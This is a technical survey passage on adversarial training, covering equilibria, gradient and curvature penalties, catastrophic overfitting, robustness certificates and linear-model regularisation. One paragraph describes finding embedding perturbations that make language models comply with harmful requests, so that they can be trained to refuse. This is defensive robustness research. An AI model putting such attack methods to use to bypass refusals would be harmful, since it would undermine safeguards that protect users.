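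Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022) proved in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* that adversarial training can fail to converge even for a linear classifier. The exact worst perturbation is known for such a classifier, so an inaccurate search can't be the cause. They treat training as a game in which the adversary perturbs the data as badly as possible for the current classifier, and the defender then fits the best classifier to the perturbed data. In their setting, the defender uses the support vector machine objective, the features are independent given the label, and each feature has opposite means in the two classes.

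Suppose a feature has mean $0.2y$ for label $y=\pm1$, and the adversary can shift it by up to $\varepsilon = 0.3$. If the feature's weight is positive, the adversary shifts it by $-0.3y$, and the mean becomes $-0.1y$. The feature now points to the wrong label, so the defender gives it a negative or zero weight. If the weight is negative, the adversary shifts the feature the other way, the mean becomes $0.5y$, and the next weight can't be negative. Balcan and colleagues show that with enough features of this kind and a strong enough penalty, the weights never converge.

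The game has an equilibrium, a pair of choices that neither side can improve on alone. At equilibrium, the adversary shifts the feature by only $-0.2y$, which makes its mean zero, and the defender gives it no weight. Because the feature has no weight, the adversary gains nothing by shifting it further. Every equilibrium has the same classifier, which ignores all features whose means are no larger than $\varepsilon$. Substituting the formula for the worst perturbation into the loss and minimising the result directly also gives these features zero weight. In an experiment with synthetic data, alternating training reached perfect clean accuracy and zero robust accuracy.

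The theorem applies most directly to a defender who refits the classifier completely in every round. PGD training instead takes one small parameter step and then searches for new perturbations. For a linear classifier with exact perturbations, this is subgradient descent on the worst-case loss, which is much closer to the method that works. The theorem is a good reason not to train for long on a stored set of adversarial examples.

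### The loss that the adversary maximises

Training aims to reduce classification errors, but errors are all-or-nothing and have no useful gradient, so both sides of the min-max problem use cross-entropy instead. Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, object to the adversary's use of it. Suitably scaled, cross-entropy is an upper bound on the error, so the defender can limit the error by minimising it, but the adversary can increase it without causing an error.

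For example, suppose there are four labels. One perturbation gives the correct label a probability of 0.4 and the others 0.2 each, so the answer is still right and the cross-entropy is 0.92. Another gives the correct label 0.45 and one wrong label 0.55, so the answer is wrong but the cross-entropy is only 0.80. An adversary who maximises cross-entropy chooses the first. This can't happen with two labels, because the loss depends only on the score margin.

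Robey and colleagues give the adversary and the defender different objectives. For each wrong label $j$, the adversary maximises the score of $j$ minus the score of the correct label, and then picks the label with the largest difference. If these searches are exact, they find an error whenever one exists. The defender minimises cross-entropy at the resulting perturbation. The procedure resembles the label-by-label attack of Huang and colleagues from 2015, and like that attack it needs more computation as the number of labels grows. According to Cevher, training this way on CIFAR-10 showed no robust overfitting, the fall in robust test accuracy that occurs late in PGD training.

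The mismatch may matter less for measuring robustness. When Mądry and colleagues attacked their wide CIFAR-10 network using a loss based on score differences, the network was 46.8% accurate, compared with 45.8% when the attack used cross-entropy. But they did not search separately for each wrong label, so a stronger version of the score-difference attack might have found more errors.

### Perturbed embeddings in language models

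The input to a language model is a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so an attacker can't move a token a small distance along a gradient. Since 2024, several groups have therefore applied the min-max problem to the embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens inside the model. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux et al., 2024) searched for small embedding perturbations that make a model comply with harmful requests, and trained the model to refuse despite them. The resulting models also resisted attacks that change the text itself. The formulation doesn't guarantee this, because replacing one token with another can move its embedding much further than the training radius. Most points near an embedding also correspond to no possible input, as with disturbances in the feature space of a kernel machine, so the model may use part of its capacity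 to resist attacks that no user could carry out.

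## Adversarial training as a penalty on gradients and curvature

For small perturbations, the worst-case loss of a neural network is roughly the ordinary loss plus a penalty on the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The approximation requires the loss to be nearly linear across the whole uncertainty set, and single-step training can collapse when it isn't.

### The gradient penalty

Write $g = \nabla_x \ell(f_\theta(x),y)$ for the input gradient. A small perturbation changes the loss by about $g\cdot\delta$, so the dual-norm identity gives

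$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ell(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)\;\approx\;\ell(f_\theta(x),y)+\varepsilon\|g\|_*.$$

In *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*, Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015) derived this penalty from the min-max problem for every $\ell_p$ norm. They preferred the Euclidean version because it treats all directions alike. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) traced input-gradient penalties to Drucker and LeCun, who proposed them in 1991 to improve generalisation. They also showed that averaging the clean and perturbed losses, as Goodfellow and colleagues did, halves the coefficient to $\varepsilon/2$.

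Minimising this penalty directly requires the derivative of a gradient. According to *Unifying Adversarial Training Algorithms with Flexible Deep Data Gradient Regularization* (2016), early work had difficulty computing it and used approximations instead. Training on perturbed examples avoids the problem. Let $u$ be the vector of norm one that maximises $u\cdot g$, so that the single-step attack is $\delta=\varepsilon u$. If $u$ is unique, Danskin's theorem lets us hold it fixed while differentiating $\|g\|_* = u\cdot g$, and the parameter gradient of the penalised loss is

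$$\nabla_\theta\ell(\theta,x)+\varepsilon\,\nabla_\theta\big(u\cdot\nabla_x\ell(\theta,x)\big).$$

Here $\ell(\theta,x)$ denotes the loss at $x$. If the loss is smooth, expanding the parameter gradient at the perturbed example, $\nabla_\theta\ell(\theta,x+\varepsilon u)$, in powers of $\varepsilon$ gives the same two terms plus an error of order $\varepsilon^2$. A training step on the perturbed example is therefore, to first order in $\varepsilon$, a step on the penalised loss.

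How small $\varepsilon$ must be for the first-order formula to be accurate depends on the model. For the image classifier from the first section, with $\|w\|_1=100$, a score margin of 2 and logistic loss, the input gradient has dual norm 11.9. At $\varepsilon=0.003$ the formula predicts a rise in loss of 0.036, and the true worst case is 0.041. At $\varepsilon=0.03$ it predicts 0.36, but the true worst case is 1.19.

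Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested the approximation on small convolutional networks for CIFAR-10. Networks trained with a gradient penalty and networks trained on single-step perturbations had almost the same gradient norms, accuracy and vulnerability at matching values of $\varepsilon$. PGD training gave the same trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability. The gradient's $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ norms were nearly proportional across the trained networks, so penalising one also protected against attacks corresponding to the other. But the test attacks changed each pixel by at most 0.5% of its range, about a sixth of the usual 8/255. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about larger perturbations, for which single-step and PGD training can give completely different results.

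### Vulnerability and the number of pixels

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out that a typical weight in a new network gets smaller as the number of inputs $d$ grows, so vulnerability grows more slowly than the linear rate Goodfellow and colleagues had predicted. Programmers usually choose initial weights with a variance inversely proportional to the number of inputs to each unit, so that signals neither grow nor fade from layer to layer. A typical weight on the input then has size $1/\sqrt d$, and the sum of $d$ absolute weights grows as $\sqrt d$.

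They prove that the input gradient of a deep network follows the same rule, almost regardless of its architecture. The theorem applies to feedforward networks of rectified linear units at initialisation, under the following conditions:

- The weights have mean zero and variance $2/k$ for a unit with $k$ inputs. They are independent between layers and uncorrelated within a unit.
- Each rectified linear unit switches off half of its inputs, independently of the weights.
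- Every input has an equivalent set of paths to the output. Convolutional networks satisfy this except near the edges of the image.

The theorem doesn't cover residual networks. Where it applies, going from 32 to 256 pixels per side multiplies $d$ by 64 and the first-order damage by 8.

Training destroys the independence of the weights, so the gradients of trained networks have to be measured. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images to 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side by copying pixels, and trained a similar network at each size. The gradient norms still grew as $\sqrt d$, while clean accuracy did not depend on image size. Stronger PGD training weakened this growth until it nearly disappeared, at which point accuracy began to fall.

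Copying pixels adds no information, and a network could cancel the effect by averaging each block back into one pixel. The extra vulnerability in this experiment therefore comes from the trained networks, not the classification task.

### When the loss curves

The next term in the expansion involves the matrix $H$ of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the inputs:

$$\ell(x+\delta)\approx\ell(x)+g\cdot\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\delta.$$

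This term grows with the square of the perturbation's size. If the curvature $\delta^\top H\delta$ is positive, the linear estimate is too low, as in the example with logistic loss. Adding the second-order term in that example raises the estimate from 0.36 to 0.83, still below the true 1.19. Lyu and colleagues also derived a second-order term, $\tfrac12\varepsilon^2\|g\|_*^2$ in its general form, but they left out the curvature of the network's output probabilities. Their version gives an estimate of only 0.42.

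Negative curvature is worse for training because a full-length step can overshoot the maximum. Suppose a single input can move by $|\delta|\le1$ and the loss changes by $\delta-2\delta^2$. The slope at $\delta=0$ is 1, so the single-step attack chooses $\delta=1$. The linear estimate is a rise of 1, but the loss falls by 1. The worst case is $\delta=0.25$, where the loss rises by 0.125. An attack that takes several steps of 0.1 would get close to this point.

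Now suppose training can change the coefficients $a$ and $b$, where a perturbation $\delta$ changes the loss by $a\delta-b\delta^2$. If $(a,b)$ goes from $(1,2)$ to $(10,11)$, the single-step attack still uses $\delta=1$ and still lowers the loss by 1, and the clean loss can stay the same. The single-step objective therefore doesn't penalise this change, even though the largest possible rise in loss, $a^2/(4b)$, grows from 0.125 to about 2.27.

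### Catastrophic overfitting

In catastrophic overfitting, a network in single-step training suddenly loses almost all its accuracy under multi-step attacks, while its accuracy under the training attack stays high or rises. It differs from robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy falls gradually. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, compared wide residual networks that they had trained on CIFAR-10 with different numbers of attack steps, at $\varepsilon=8/255$. They measured how far the loss departs from its linear approximation:

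$$\gamma(\varepsilon,x)=\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\big|\ell(x+\delta)-\ell(x)-\delta\cdot\nabla_x\ell(x)\big|.$$

| Attack steps in training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Typical $\gamma$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.42% | 0.0% | about 10 |
| 2 | 83.67% | 0.0% | about 10 |
| 4 | 87.70% | 45.91% | about 0.1 |
| 8 | 87.20% | 46.03% | about 0.1 |
| 16 | 86.78% | 46.14% | about 0.1 |

Increasing the number of steps from two to four sharply raises robust accuracy and cuts the departure from linearity by a factor of about a hundred. Further steps make little difference.

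*Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) identified the collapse and, according to *SORA* (2026), showed that starting the single step from a random point can prevent it. *Understanding and improving fast adversarial training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) proposed a regulariser that keeps the input gradients at nearby points aligned. It discourages disagreements like the one in the worked example, where the slope is 1 at $\delta=0$ and $-3$ at $\delta=1$.

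Benchmark results in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* suggest that gradient alignment is more reliable than random starts. On CIFAR-10, random starts gave 43.09% accuracy under AutoAttack, with a standard deviation of 5.33 points between runs, and gradient alignment gave 47.99%, with a standard deviation of 0.62. Single-step training without either gave 37.28%. The benchmark keeps the checkpoint with the best validation robustness, usually from before the collapse, so this figure isn't close to zero. Multi-step PGD training reached 44.33%, or 50.49% with averaged weights.

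*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, by Chao Pan, also gives the most detailed recent account of the collapse. Pan repeated plain single-step training on CIFAR-10, saving the weights and their running average every 100 batches. Between two consecutive checkpoints, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine between the single-step direction and the PGD direction fell from 0.82 to zero, so the training attack no longer pointed towards the worst perturbations.

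Pan then moved the weights in a straight line from the running average, which was still robust, to the collapsed network, recomputing the single-step attack at each point. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its level throughout, but robust accuracy fell by 69–77%. The training loss had no barrier between the two networks and gave almost no signal to push the weights back. This is the same situation as in the example with coefficients $a$ and $b$, but in a real network.

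The flat path explains why training doesn't repair the collapse, but not why the collapse starts. Pan suggests that training noise moves the weights randomly along flat directions, and that averaging cancels this movement. He therefore resets the weights to their running average when validation robustness drops by more than 8 points. He tested the reset on a more elaborate single-step method that otherwise collapsed in half its runs. None of the four runs with the reset collapsed, but so few runs are consistent with a failure rate as high as 53%. The reset fails for plain single-step training, which he attributes to a persistent bias in how the weights drift. But he measured the flat path in plain single-step training, so random movement can't fully explain the collapse he recorded.

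Overshooting may be part of the missing cause. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that some training examples have a lower loss after the single attack step than before it, as in the worked example. A few such examples appear before the collapse, and penalising changes in them prevents it. This supports the view that the loss surface is already slightly distorted while robustness is still high.

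Other recent explanations describe what a collapsed network has learnt. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) finds that the network has almost completely forgotten features that several classes share. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor attack, in which a network learns to respond to a planted trigger. The comparison fits the single-step networks of Mądry and colleagues, which classified perturbed images better than clean ones. Neither explanation conflicts with Pan's measurements.

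Single-step training can avoid this outcome. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) adapts the norm of the attack to the gradient, using 1.02 times as much computation as plain single-step training. With a noisy start and an added consistency term, the method reached 49.62% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10.

### Penalising curvature directly

If adversarial training works by making the loss more linear, a penalty on curvature should give similar robustness without perturbed examples. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, confirmed that adversarial fine-tuning greatly reduces the curvature of the loss around test images. They measured curvature by comparing gradients a short distance apart, because the scores of a network of rectified linear units are piecewise linear and have no curvature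 at a single point.

They then bounded the smallest Euclidean perturbation $r$ that causes an error, under the quadratic approximation. Let $c$ be the rise in loss needed for an error, and let $\nu>0$ be the largest eigenvalue of $H$. A perturbation of length $\|r\|_2$ raises the loss by at most $\|g\|_2\|r\|_2+\tfrac12\nu\|r\|_2^2$. Setting this equal to $c$ gives

$$\|r\|_2\;\ge\;\frac{\|g\|_2}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1+\frac{2\nu c}{\|g\|_2^2}}-1\right).$$

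With $\|g\|_2=c=1$, the bound is near 1 when $\nu$ is near 0, and it falls to 0.5 at $\nu=4$ and 0.33 at $\nu=12$. Low curvature therefore helps even when the gradient stays the same. This is consistent with the view of Goodfellow and colleagues that linearity causes adversarial examples, because a linear score is vulnerable through its slope, and upward curvature adds to the slope's effect.

The penalty of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, called CURE, is

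$$\|\nabla_x\ell(x+hz)-\nabla_x\ell(x)\|_2^2,$$

where $z$ is the sign of the gradient, rescaled to length one, and $h$ is a short distance. It discourages curvature of either sign along the direction of the single-step attack. They fine-tuned ordinary CIFAR-10 networks with it for 20 epochs and tested them with 20-step PGD at $\varepsilon=8/255$. A standard residual network went from 0.0% to 36.3% robust accuracy, compared with 43.7% for PGD training. A wide network reached 41.4%, compared with 45.8%. A longer PGD attack reduced the 41.4% only to 41.1%, and an attack that used no gradients found fewer errors, so useless gradients probably do not explain the result.

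Qin and colleagues penalised non-linearity over the whole ball instead. By the triangle inequality, for every allowed perturbation,

$$|\ell(x+\delta)-\ell(x)|\;\le\;|\delta\cdot\nabla_x\ell(x)|+\gamma(\varepsilon,x).$$

Their local linearity regulariser (LLR) adds weighted versions of both terms on the right to the clean loss, using the perturbation at which the linear approximation is worst. They compared it with their own versions of PGD training and CURE on a wide residual network with smooth activations. The stronger of two attacks searched separately for each wrong label:

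| Training | Clean | Single search | Search for each label |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 85.27% | 55.26% | 49.79% |
| CURE | 84.45% | 47.69% | 45.51% |
| LLR | 86.28% | 54.95% | 52.81% |

PGD training looks best under the weaker attack but loses 5.5 points under the stronger one. Qin and colleagues suggest that ordinary adversarial training may also make gradients somewhat misleading.

LLR trains much faster than PGD training because a nearly linear loss needs only a short search. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, LLR with two search steps reached 47.0% robust accuracy at $\varepsilon=4/255$, compared with 39.7% for PGD training with 30 steps. Training took 7 hours instead of 36 on the same hardware. At $\varepsilon=16/255$, both methods had about 6% robust accuracy, and LLR had lower clean accuracy, at 51.2% compared with 64.1% for PGD training.

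These experiments show that reducing curvature reproduces most or all of the benefit at moderate radii. They don't show that linearity alone is responsible, since a loss can be perfectly linear and still steep. With cross-entropy, a penalty on curvature also reduces the slope. Take a logistic classifier with a linear score, let $p$ be the probability of the correct label and let $s=w\cdot\delta$. The first-order change in loss has size $(1-p)|s|$, and the second-order term is $K=\tfrac12p(1-p)s^2$. Hence

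$$\big((1-p)s\big)^2=\frac{2(1-p)}{p}K\le\frac{2K}{p}.$$

Unless $p$ is small, a small $K$ implies a small slope. Qin and colleagues prove an approximate version of this inequality for networks. Training with the linearity term alone and two search steps gave 44.50% robust accuracy, whereas PGD training with two steps gave 0%.

### Operator norms

A network with several labels has a vector of scores, and its Jacobian $J(x)$ is the matrix of their derivatives with respect to the inputs. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, consider an adversary who tries to change this vector as much as possible. For a small perturbation,

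$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}\|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\|_q\approx\varepsilon\|J(x)\|_{p,q},\qquad \|J\|_{p,q}=\max_{\|v\|_p=1}\|Jv\|_q.$$

The quantity on the right is an operator norm, the largest factor by which $J$ can amplify a perturbation. If there is only one score, $J$ has a single row and the operator norm is the dual norm of that row. For a network with rectified linear units, the approximation is exact as long as the perturbation switches no unit on or off.

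Roth and colleagues prove that training against this adversary with projected gradient steps is equivalent to penalising the operator norm at each example. In the Euclidean case, the attack becomes the power method in the limit of large steps. This is a standard way to find a matrix's largest singular value. Each round multiplies the current direction by $J$, then by $J^\top$, and rescales the result. Suppose $J$ multiplies one input coordinate by 3 and another by 1. It amplifies a direction with equal parts of both by a factor of 2.24. One round raises this factor to 2.98, close to the maximum of 3. Miyato and colleagues used a similar iteration for virtual adversarial training.

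In the experiments, adversarial training reduced the singular values of the Jacobian, and both kinds of training made networks significantly more linear around the data. The equivalence applies to a loss on the distance between clean and perturbed scores, not to the usual cross-entropy loss. The penalty takes as much computation as PGD training, so it is mainly useful as an explanation.

Penalising $J$ limits the network's sensitivity at the data, whereas the penalty on each layer's norm that Szegedy and colleagues proposed limits it over the whole input space. A good robust classifier is nearly constant around the examples of each class and changes sharply in the empty space between classes. A bound over the whole input space mostly reflects those sharp changes, which do no harm if they are far enough from the data.

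### Small gradients that hide vulnerability

A small input gradient at an example doesn't guarantee that the loss stays low nearby. Multiplying the weights and offset by 10 in the earlier image classifier, with $\|w\|_1=100$ and a score margin of 2, doesn't change its answers or any distance to the decision boundary. But the margin rises to 20, where the logistic loss is almost flat, and the dual norm of the input gradient drops from 11.9 to about 0.000002. For $\varepsilon=0.03$, the penalty formula then predicts almost no rise in loss, but the worst perturbation lowers the margin by 30, to $-10$, and raises the loss to about 10.

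An attack on the score difference still finds this perturbation immediately, because the gradient of the score hasn't vanished. That attack can fail too if the scores themselves are flat at the data and steep a short distance away. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues warn that training for small gradients can therefore give a false sense of robustness.

Catastrophic overfitting ends in a similar state. In Pan's experiment, the network's accuracy under a three-step attack rose to 86% while its accuracy under a ten-step attack collapsed. Weak multi-step attacks can therefore miss the failure completely.

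A small gradient removes vulnerability only if it stays small throughout the ball. Integrating the slope along a straight line from $x$ to $x+\delta$ gives

$$\ell(x+\delta)-\ell(x)\le\varepsilon\max_{\|\delta'\|\le\varepsilon}\|\nabla_x\ell(x+\delta')\|_*.$$

This inequality holds at any radius, with no linear approximation.

### Certificates from a local Lipschitz bound

The same argument, applied to scores, proves that no attack within a certain distance can succeed. Let $m_j(x)$ be the score of the network's chosen label minus the score of label $j$. Suppose that $\|\nabla m_j\|_*\le L_j(R)$ everywhere in the ball of radius $R$ around $x$. A perturbation within the ball can lower $m_j$ by at most $L_j(R)\|\delta\|$, so the answer can't change if

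$$\|\delta\|<\min\Big(R,\;\min_j\frac{m_j(x)}{L_j(R)}\Big).$$

For example, suppose there is a single competing label and the score difference is 2. If the gradient is bounded by 50 within radius 0.03, the ratio of the score difference to the bound is 0.04, so the certificate covers the full 0.03. If the bound rises to 80 within radius 0.05, the certified radius is only 0.025. One can try several radii and keep the largest certified radius. For a linear classifier, the certificate is exact.

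In *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, Hein and Andriushchenko (2017) introduced guarantees of this kind, with a separate lower bound for each input. They also proposed the Cross-Lipschitz regulariser, which penalises differences between the gradients of the class scores. Penalising differences makes sense because adding the same function to every score doesn't change the predicted class. They reported better robustness with little or no loss of accuracy. In the later comparison by Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, strong gradient penalties on the loss gave much better trade-offs between accuracy and vulnerability.

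Finding $L_j(R)$ is difficult. A gradient search for the steepest point in the ball may miss it, which would make the certificate invalid. Multiplying the norms of the layers gives a valid bound, but usually a very loose one.

If $M$ is a proven upper bound on the curvature of a smooth score difference, the bound of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues becomes a certificate, with $M$ in place of $\nu$, the score difference in place of $c$ and its gradient at $x$ in place of $g$. The certificate uses the actual gradient at the example and needs a worst-case bound only on how fast the gradient can change. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) calculates curvature bounds layer by layer and proposes penalising them during training. If every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 in the Euclidean norm, the curvature bound for the network is the sum of the bounds for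 its layers.

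## A budget for each example or for the whole sample: linear models and Wasserstein balls

For a linear model, the worst-case loss has an exact formula. This formula shows how a separate budget for each example differs from both an ordinary penalty on the weights and a budget shared across the sample.

### Exact objectives for linear models

The dual-norm identity has already given the worst-case hinge, logistic and squared losses. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, extend this to any convex loss $\ell$ of the score. The scores within the adversary's reach form an interval, and a convex function on an interval is largest at one of the two endpoints, so

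$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ell(w\cdot(x+\delta)) = \max_{s=\pm1}\ell(w\cdot x+s\,\varepsilon\|w\|_*).$$

With score margins $m_i$ and residuals $r_i$, the training objectives for the hinge, logistic and squared losses are

$$\frac1n\sum_i\max(0,\,1-m_i+\varepsilon\|w\|_*),\qquad \frac1n\sum_i\log\big(1+e^{-m_i+\varepsilon\|w\|_*}\big),\qquad \frac1n\sum_i\big(|r_i|+\varepsilon\|w\|_*\big)^2.$$

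All three are convex in the weights, so a standard solver can find the global minimum without searching for perturbations.

### A penalty inside the loss

Goodfellow and colleagues had already pointed out that the subtracted norm, unlike an ordinary penalty, hardly affects examples with large margins. The slope of the loss at each perturbed example determines the size of the effect. With logistic loss, a small increase in $\|w\|_*$ raises the loss on example $i$ by that increase times

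$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1+e^{\,m_i-\varepsilon\|w\|_*}}.$$

For the image classifier with $\varepsilon\|w\|_*=3$, this factor is $0.73\varepsilon$ for an example with margin 2 and $0.0009\varepsilon$ for one with margin 10. The pressure to keep the norm small therefore comes almost entirely from examples that a perturbation can move near or across the boundary.

With hinge loss, a budget of $\varepsilon$ for each example adds the full $\varepsilon\|w\|_*$ to the loss of an example with margin at most 1 and nothing to the loss of one with margin above $1+\varepsilon\|w\|_*$. If 20% of the examples are in the first group and the rest are in the second, the average loss rises by $0.2\,\varepsilon\|w\|_*$. By the support vector machine theorem, a shared budget of the same total size, $n\varepsilon$, would raise it by the full $\varepsilon\|w\|_*$ on non-separable data.

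If some classifier gets every perturbed training example right, scaling up its weights indefinitely drives the logistic loss towards zero, so no finite weights minimise the objective. The classifier that training approaches then depends on the path gradient descent takes.

In regression, expanding the square gives

$$\frac1n\sum_i(|r_i|+\varepsilon\|w\|_*)^2=\frac1n\sum_i r_i^2+2\varepsilon\|w\|_*\cdot\frac1n\sum_i|r_i|+\varepsilon^2\|w\|_*^2.$$

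The middle term multiplies the weight norm by the mean absolute residual, so it penalises large weights more when the model fits badly. Xie and Huo (2024), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training Estimator under $\ell_\infty$-Perturbation*, show that for linear models under $\ell_\infty$ perturbations, the gradient penalty is $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$ times the mean absolute slope of the loss. For squared loss, the slope is $2|r|$ in absolute value, which gives the middle term.

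Ignoring safe examples can also throw away information. Olfat and Aswani (2018), in *Average Margin Regularization for Classifiers*, show this with a distribution in which half of the examples with label $+1$ lie at $(10,0)$ and the others lie at $(1,2)$ or $(1,-2)$ with equal probability. Examples with label $-1$ lie at the opposite points. If the training set contains $(10,0)$, $(1,2)$ and their opposites, but not $(1,-2)$, a support vector machine without an offset chooses weights in the direction $(1,2)$, which misclassifies a quarter of all test examples. Adversarial training with a Euclidean budget below $\sqrt5$ does no better, because $(10,0)$ is too far from the boundary to influence the weights.

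Olfat and Aswani instead subtract a multiple of the average margin from the loss, so points far from the boundary still affect the weights. With a suitable multiple, the weight direction becomes $(11,2)$ and every test example is classified correctly. The point $(1,-2)$ is then only 0.63 from the boundary, so the newly correct examples have little robustness.

### Exact interpolation at small radii

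When there are more features than examples, many weight vectors usually fit the training data perfectly. Ridge regression approaches the one with the smallest Euclidean norm as its penalty goes to zero. Ribeiro, Zachariah and Schön (2022), in *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression*, found that adversarial training switches abruptly to a minimum-norm solution while the radius is still positive.

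The simplest case has one example with $y=1$ and $\|x\|_2=1$. The best weights are a multiple $\alpha x$ of the input, and the square root of the objective is

$$|1-\alpha|+\varepsilon|\alpha|.$$

Between $\alpha=0$ and $\alpha=1$ this is a straight line with slope $\varepsilon-1$. The minimum is therefore at $\alpha=1$, a perfect fit, for any $\varepsilon<1$, and it jumps to $\alpha=0$ for $\varepsilon>1$. Ridge regression with penalty 0.1 gives $\alpha=0.91$, and it fits perfectly only when the penalty is zero.

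For $n$ examples, suppose the rows of the data matrix $X$ are linearly independent, and let $N$ be the smallest value of $\|w\|_*$ among all solutions of $Xw=y$. Convex duality supplies a vector $\alpha$ with $\alpha\cdot y=N$ and $\alpha\cdot Xw\le\|w\|_*$ for every $w$. Let $A$ be its largest absolute entry and $\bar r$ the mean absolute residual of some other weights $w$. Then

$$\|w\|_*\;\ge\;\alpha\cdot Xw\;=\;N-\alpha\cdot r\;\ge\;N-nA\bar r.$$

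Accepting residuals of average size $\bar r$ can thus reduce the norm by at most $nA\bar r$. The mean of squares is at least the square of the mean, so

$$\frac1n\sum_i(|r_i|+\varepsilon\|w\|_*)^2\;\ge\;(\bar r+\varepsilon\|w\|_*)^2\;\ge\;\big(\varepsilon N+(1-\varepsilon nA)\bar r\big)^2.$$

If $\varepsilon\le 1/(nA)$, the right side is at least $(\varepsilon N)^2$, which is the objective of the minimum-norm solution, so no other weights can do better. Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) also prove that the minimum-norm solution is no longer optimal above this threshold. In their simulation with 60 examples and 200 features, the training error dropped suddenly to zero at the predicted radius with adversarial training, but fell gradually with ridge regression and the Lasso.

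Minimum-norm solutions are therefore somewhat robust, but only when the norm they minimise matches the attack. For any linear model, an attack of radius $\varepsilon$ raises the root-mean-square error by at most $\varepsilon\|w\|_*$. Among the solutions that fit the data perfectly, the one with the smallest $\|w\|_*$ has the smallest bound. If the solution minimises the Euclidean norm but the attack is $\ell_\infty$, the bound depends on $\|w\|_1$, which can be $\sqrt d$ times as large as the Euclidean norm. Extra features can then make the model more vulnerable.

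### Zero weights at large radii, and the Lasso in between

At a large enough radius the best weights are all zero. Near $w=0$, the objective differs from its value at zero by approximately

$$\frac2n\big(\varepsilon\|w\|_*\|y\|_1-w\cdot X^\top y\big).$$

The second term is at most $\|w\|_*\|X^\top y\|$, so $w=0$ is optimal exactly when $\varepsilon\ge\|X^\top y\|/\|y\|_1$. The two training examples in the earlier least-squares calculation have inputs 3 and 4 and targets 5.2 and 8.6, so this threshold is $50/13.8\approx3.62$.

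Between the extremes, the solutions resemble those of the Lasso and ridge regression. Ribeiro and colleagues predicted the progression of diabetes in 442 patients from ten measurements of each. As they varied the radius, the weights from $\ell_\infty$ training followed almost the same paths as those from the Lasso, including which weights were zero. Training with $\ell_2$ perturbations resembled ridge regression, except that its weights reached zero.

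They prove that the solutions coincide under fairly restrictive conditions. The inputs must have mean zero, the targets must be non-negative, and the weights must satisfy $\|w\|_*\le\min_i y_i/\|x_i\|$. No prediction can then exceed its target, so the absolute residuals sum to $\sum_i y_i-w\cdot\sum_i x_i=\|y\|_1$ for all such weights. The middle term in the expanded square becomes a fixed multiple of $\|w\|_*$, so the objective is the squared error plus an increasing function of the norm. With $\ell_\infty$ perturbations, some choice of the Lasso penalty gives the same solution.

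This proof covers a model with no offset whose predictions never exceed the targets, which isn't how regressions are normally fitted. Ribeiro and colleagues give an approximate version, without the restriction on the weights, for symmetrically distributed inputs. That version probably explains more of the resemblance.

### A radius that doesn't depend on the noise level

Suppose now that $y=Xw^*+\xi$, where $w^*$ holds the true weights and $\xi$ is random noise. A useless feature $x_j$ still has some accidental association $x_j\cdot\xi$ with the noise. The Lasso needs a penalty large enough to outweigh the largest of these associations, so if the noise doubles, the penalty should double. In practice, the analyst has to estimate the noise level or try many penalties on held-out data.

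In adversarial training, the coefficient of the norm already contains the mean absolute residual, which doubles along with the noise. The condition that Ribeiro and colleagues require for $\ell_\infty$ training is

$$\varepsilon>3\,\frac{\max_j|x_j\cdot\xi|}{\sum_i|\xi_i|},$$

where the size of the noise cancels. They then show that

$$\frac1n\|X(w-w^*)\|_2^2\;\le\;8\varepsilon\|w^*\|_1\Big(\frac1n\|\xi\|_1+10\,\varepsilon\|w^*\|_1\Big).$$

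With normal noise and bounded inputs, a radius proportional to $\sqrt{(\log d)/n}$ satisfies the condition with high probability. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the bound is then of order $\sigma\sqrt{(\log d)/n}$, the same as for a Lasso whose penalty uses the true $\sigma$. The radius can be chosen without knowing $\sigma$, as can the penalty in the square-root Lasso. Like the result for kernel models with perturbed features, the bound applies to predictions at the training inputs.

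Because the noise level cancels, one can estimate a suitable radius by putting simulated noise into the formula. Ribeiro and colleagues tried this on genetic data from wheat, and the resulting model predicted about as well as a Lasso tuned by five-fold cross-validation. For large samples, this radius must lie above the interpolation threshold, because a model that reproduces its noisy targets exactly has an error of about $\sigma^2$, which doesn't shrink with sample size as the bound does.

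### How fast the radius should shrink

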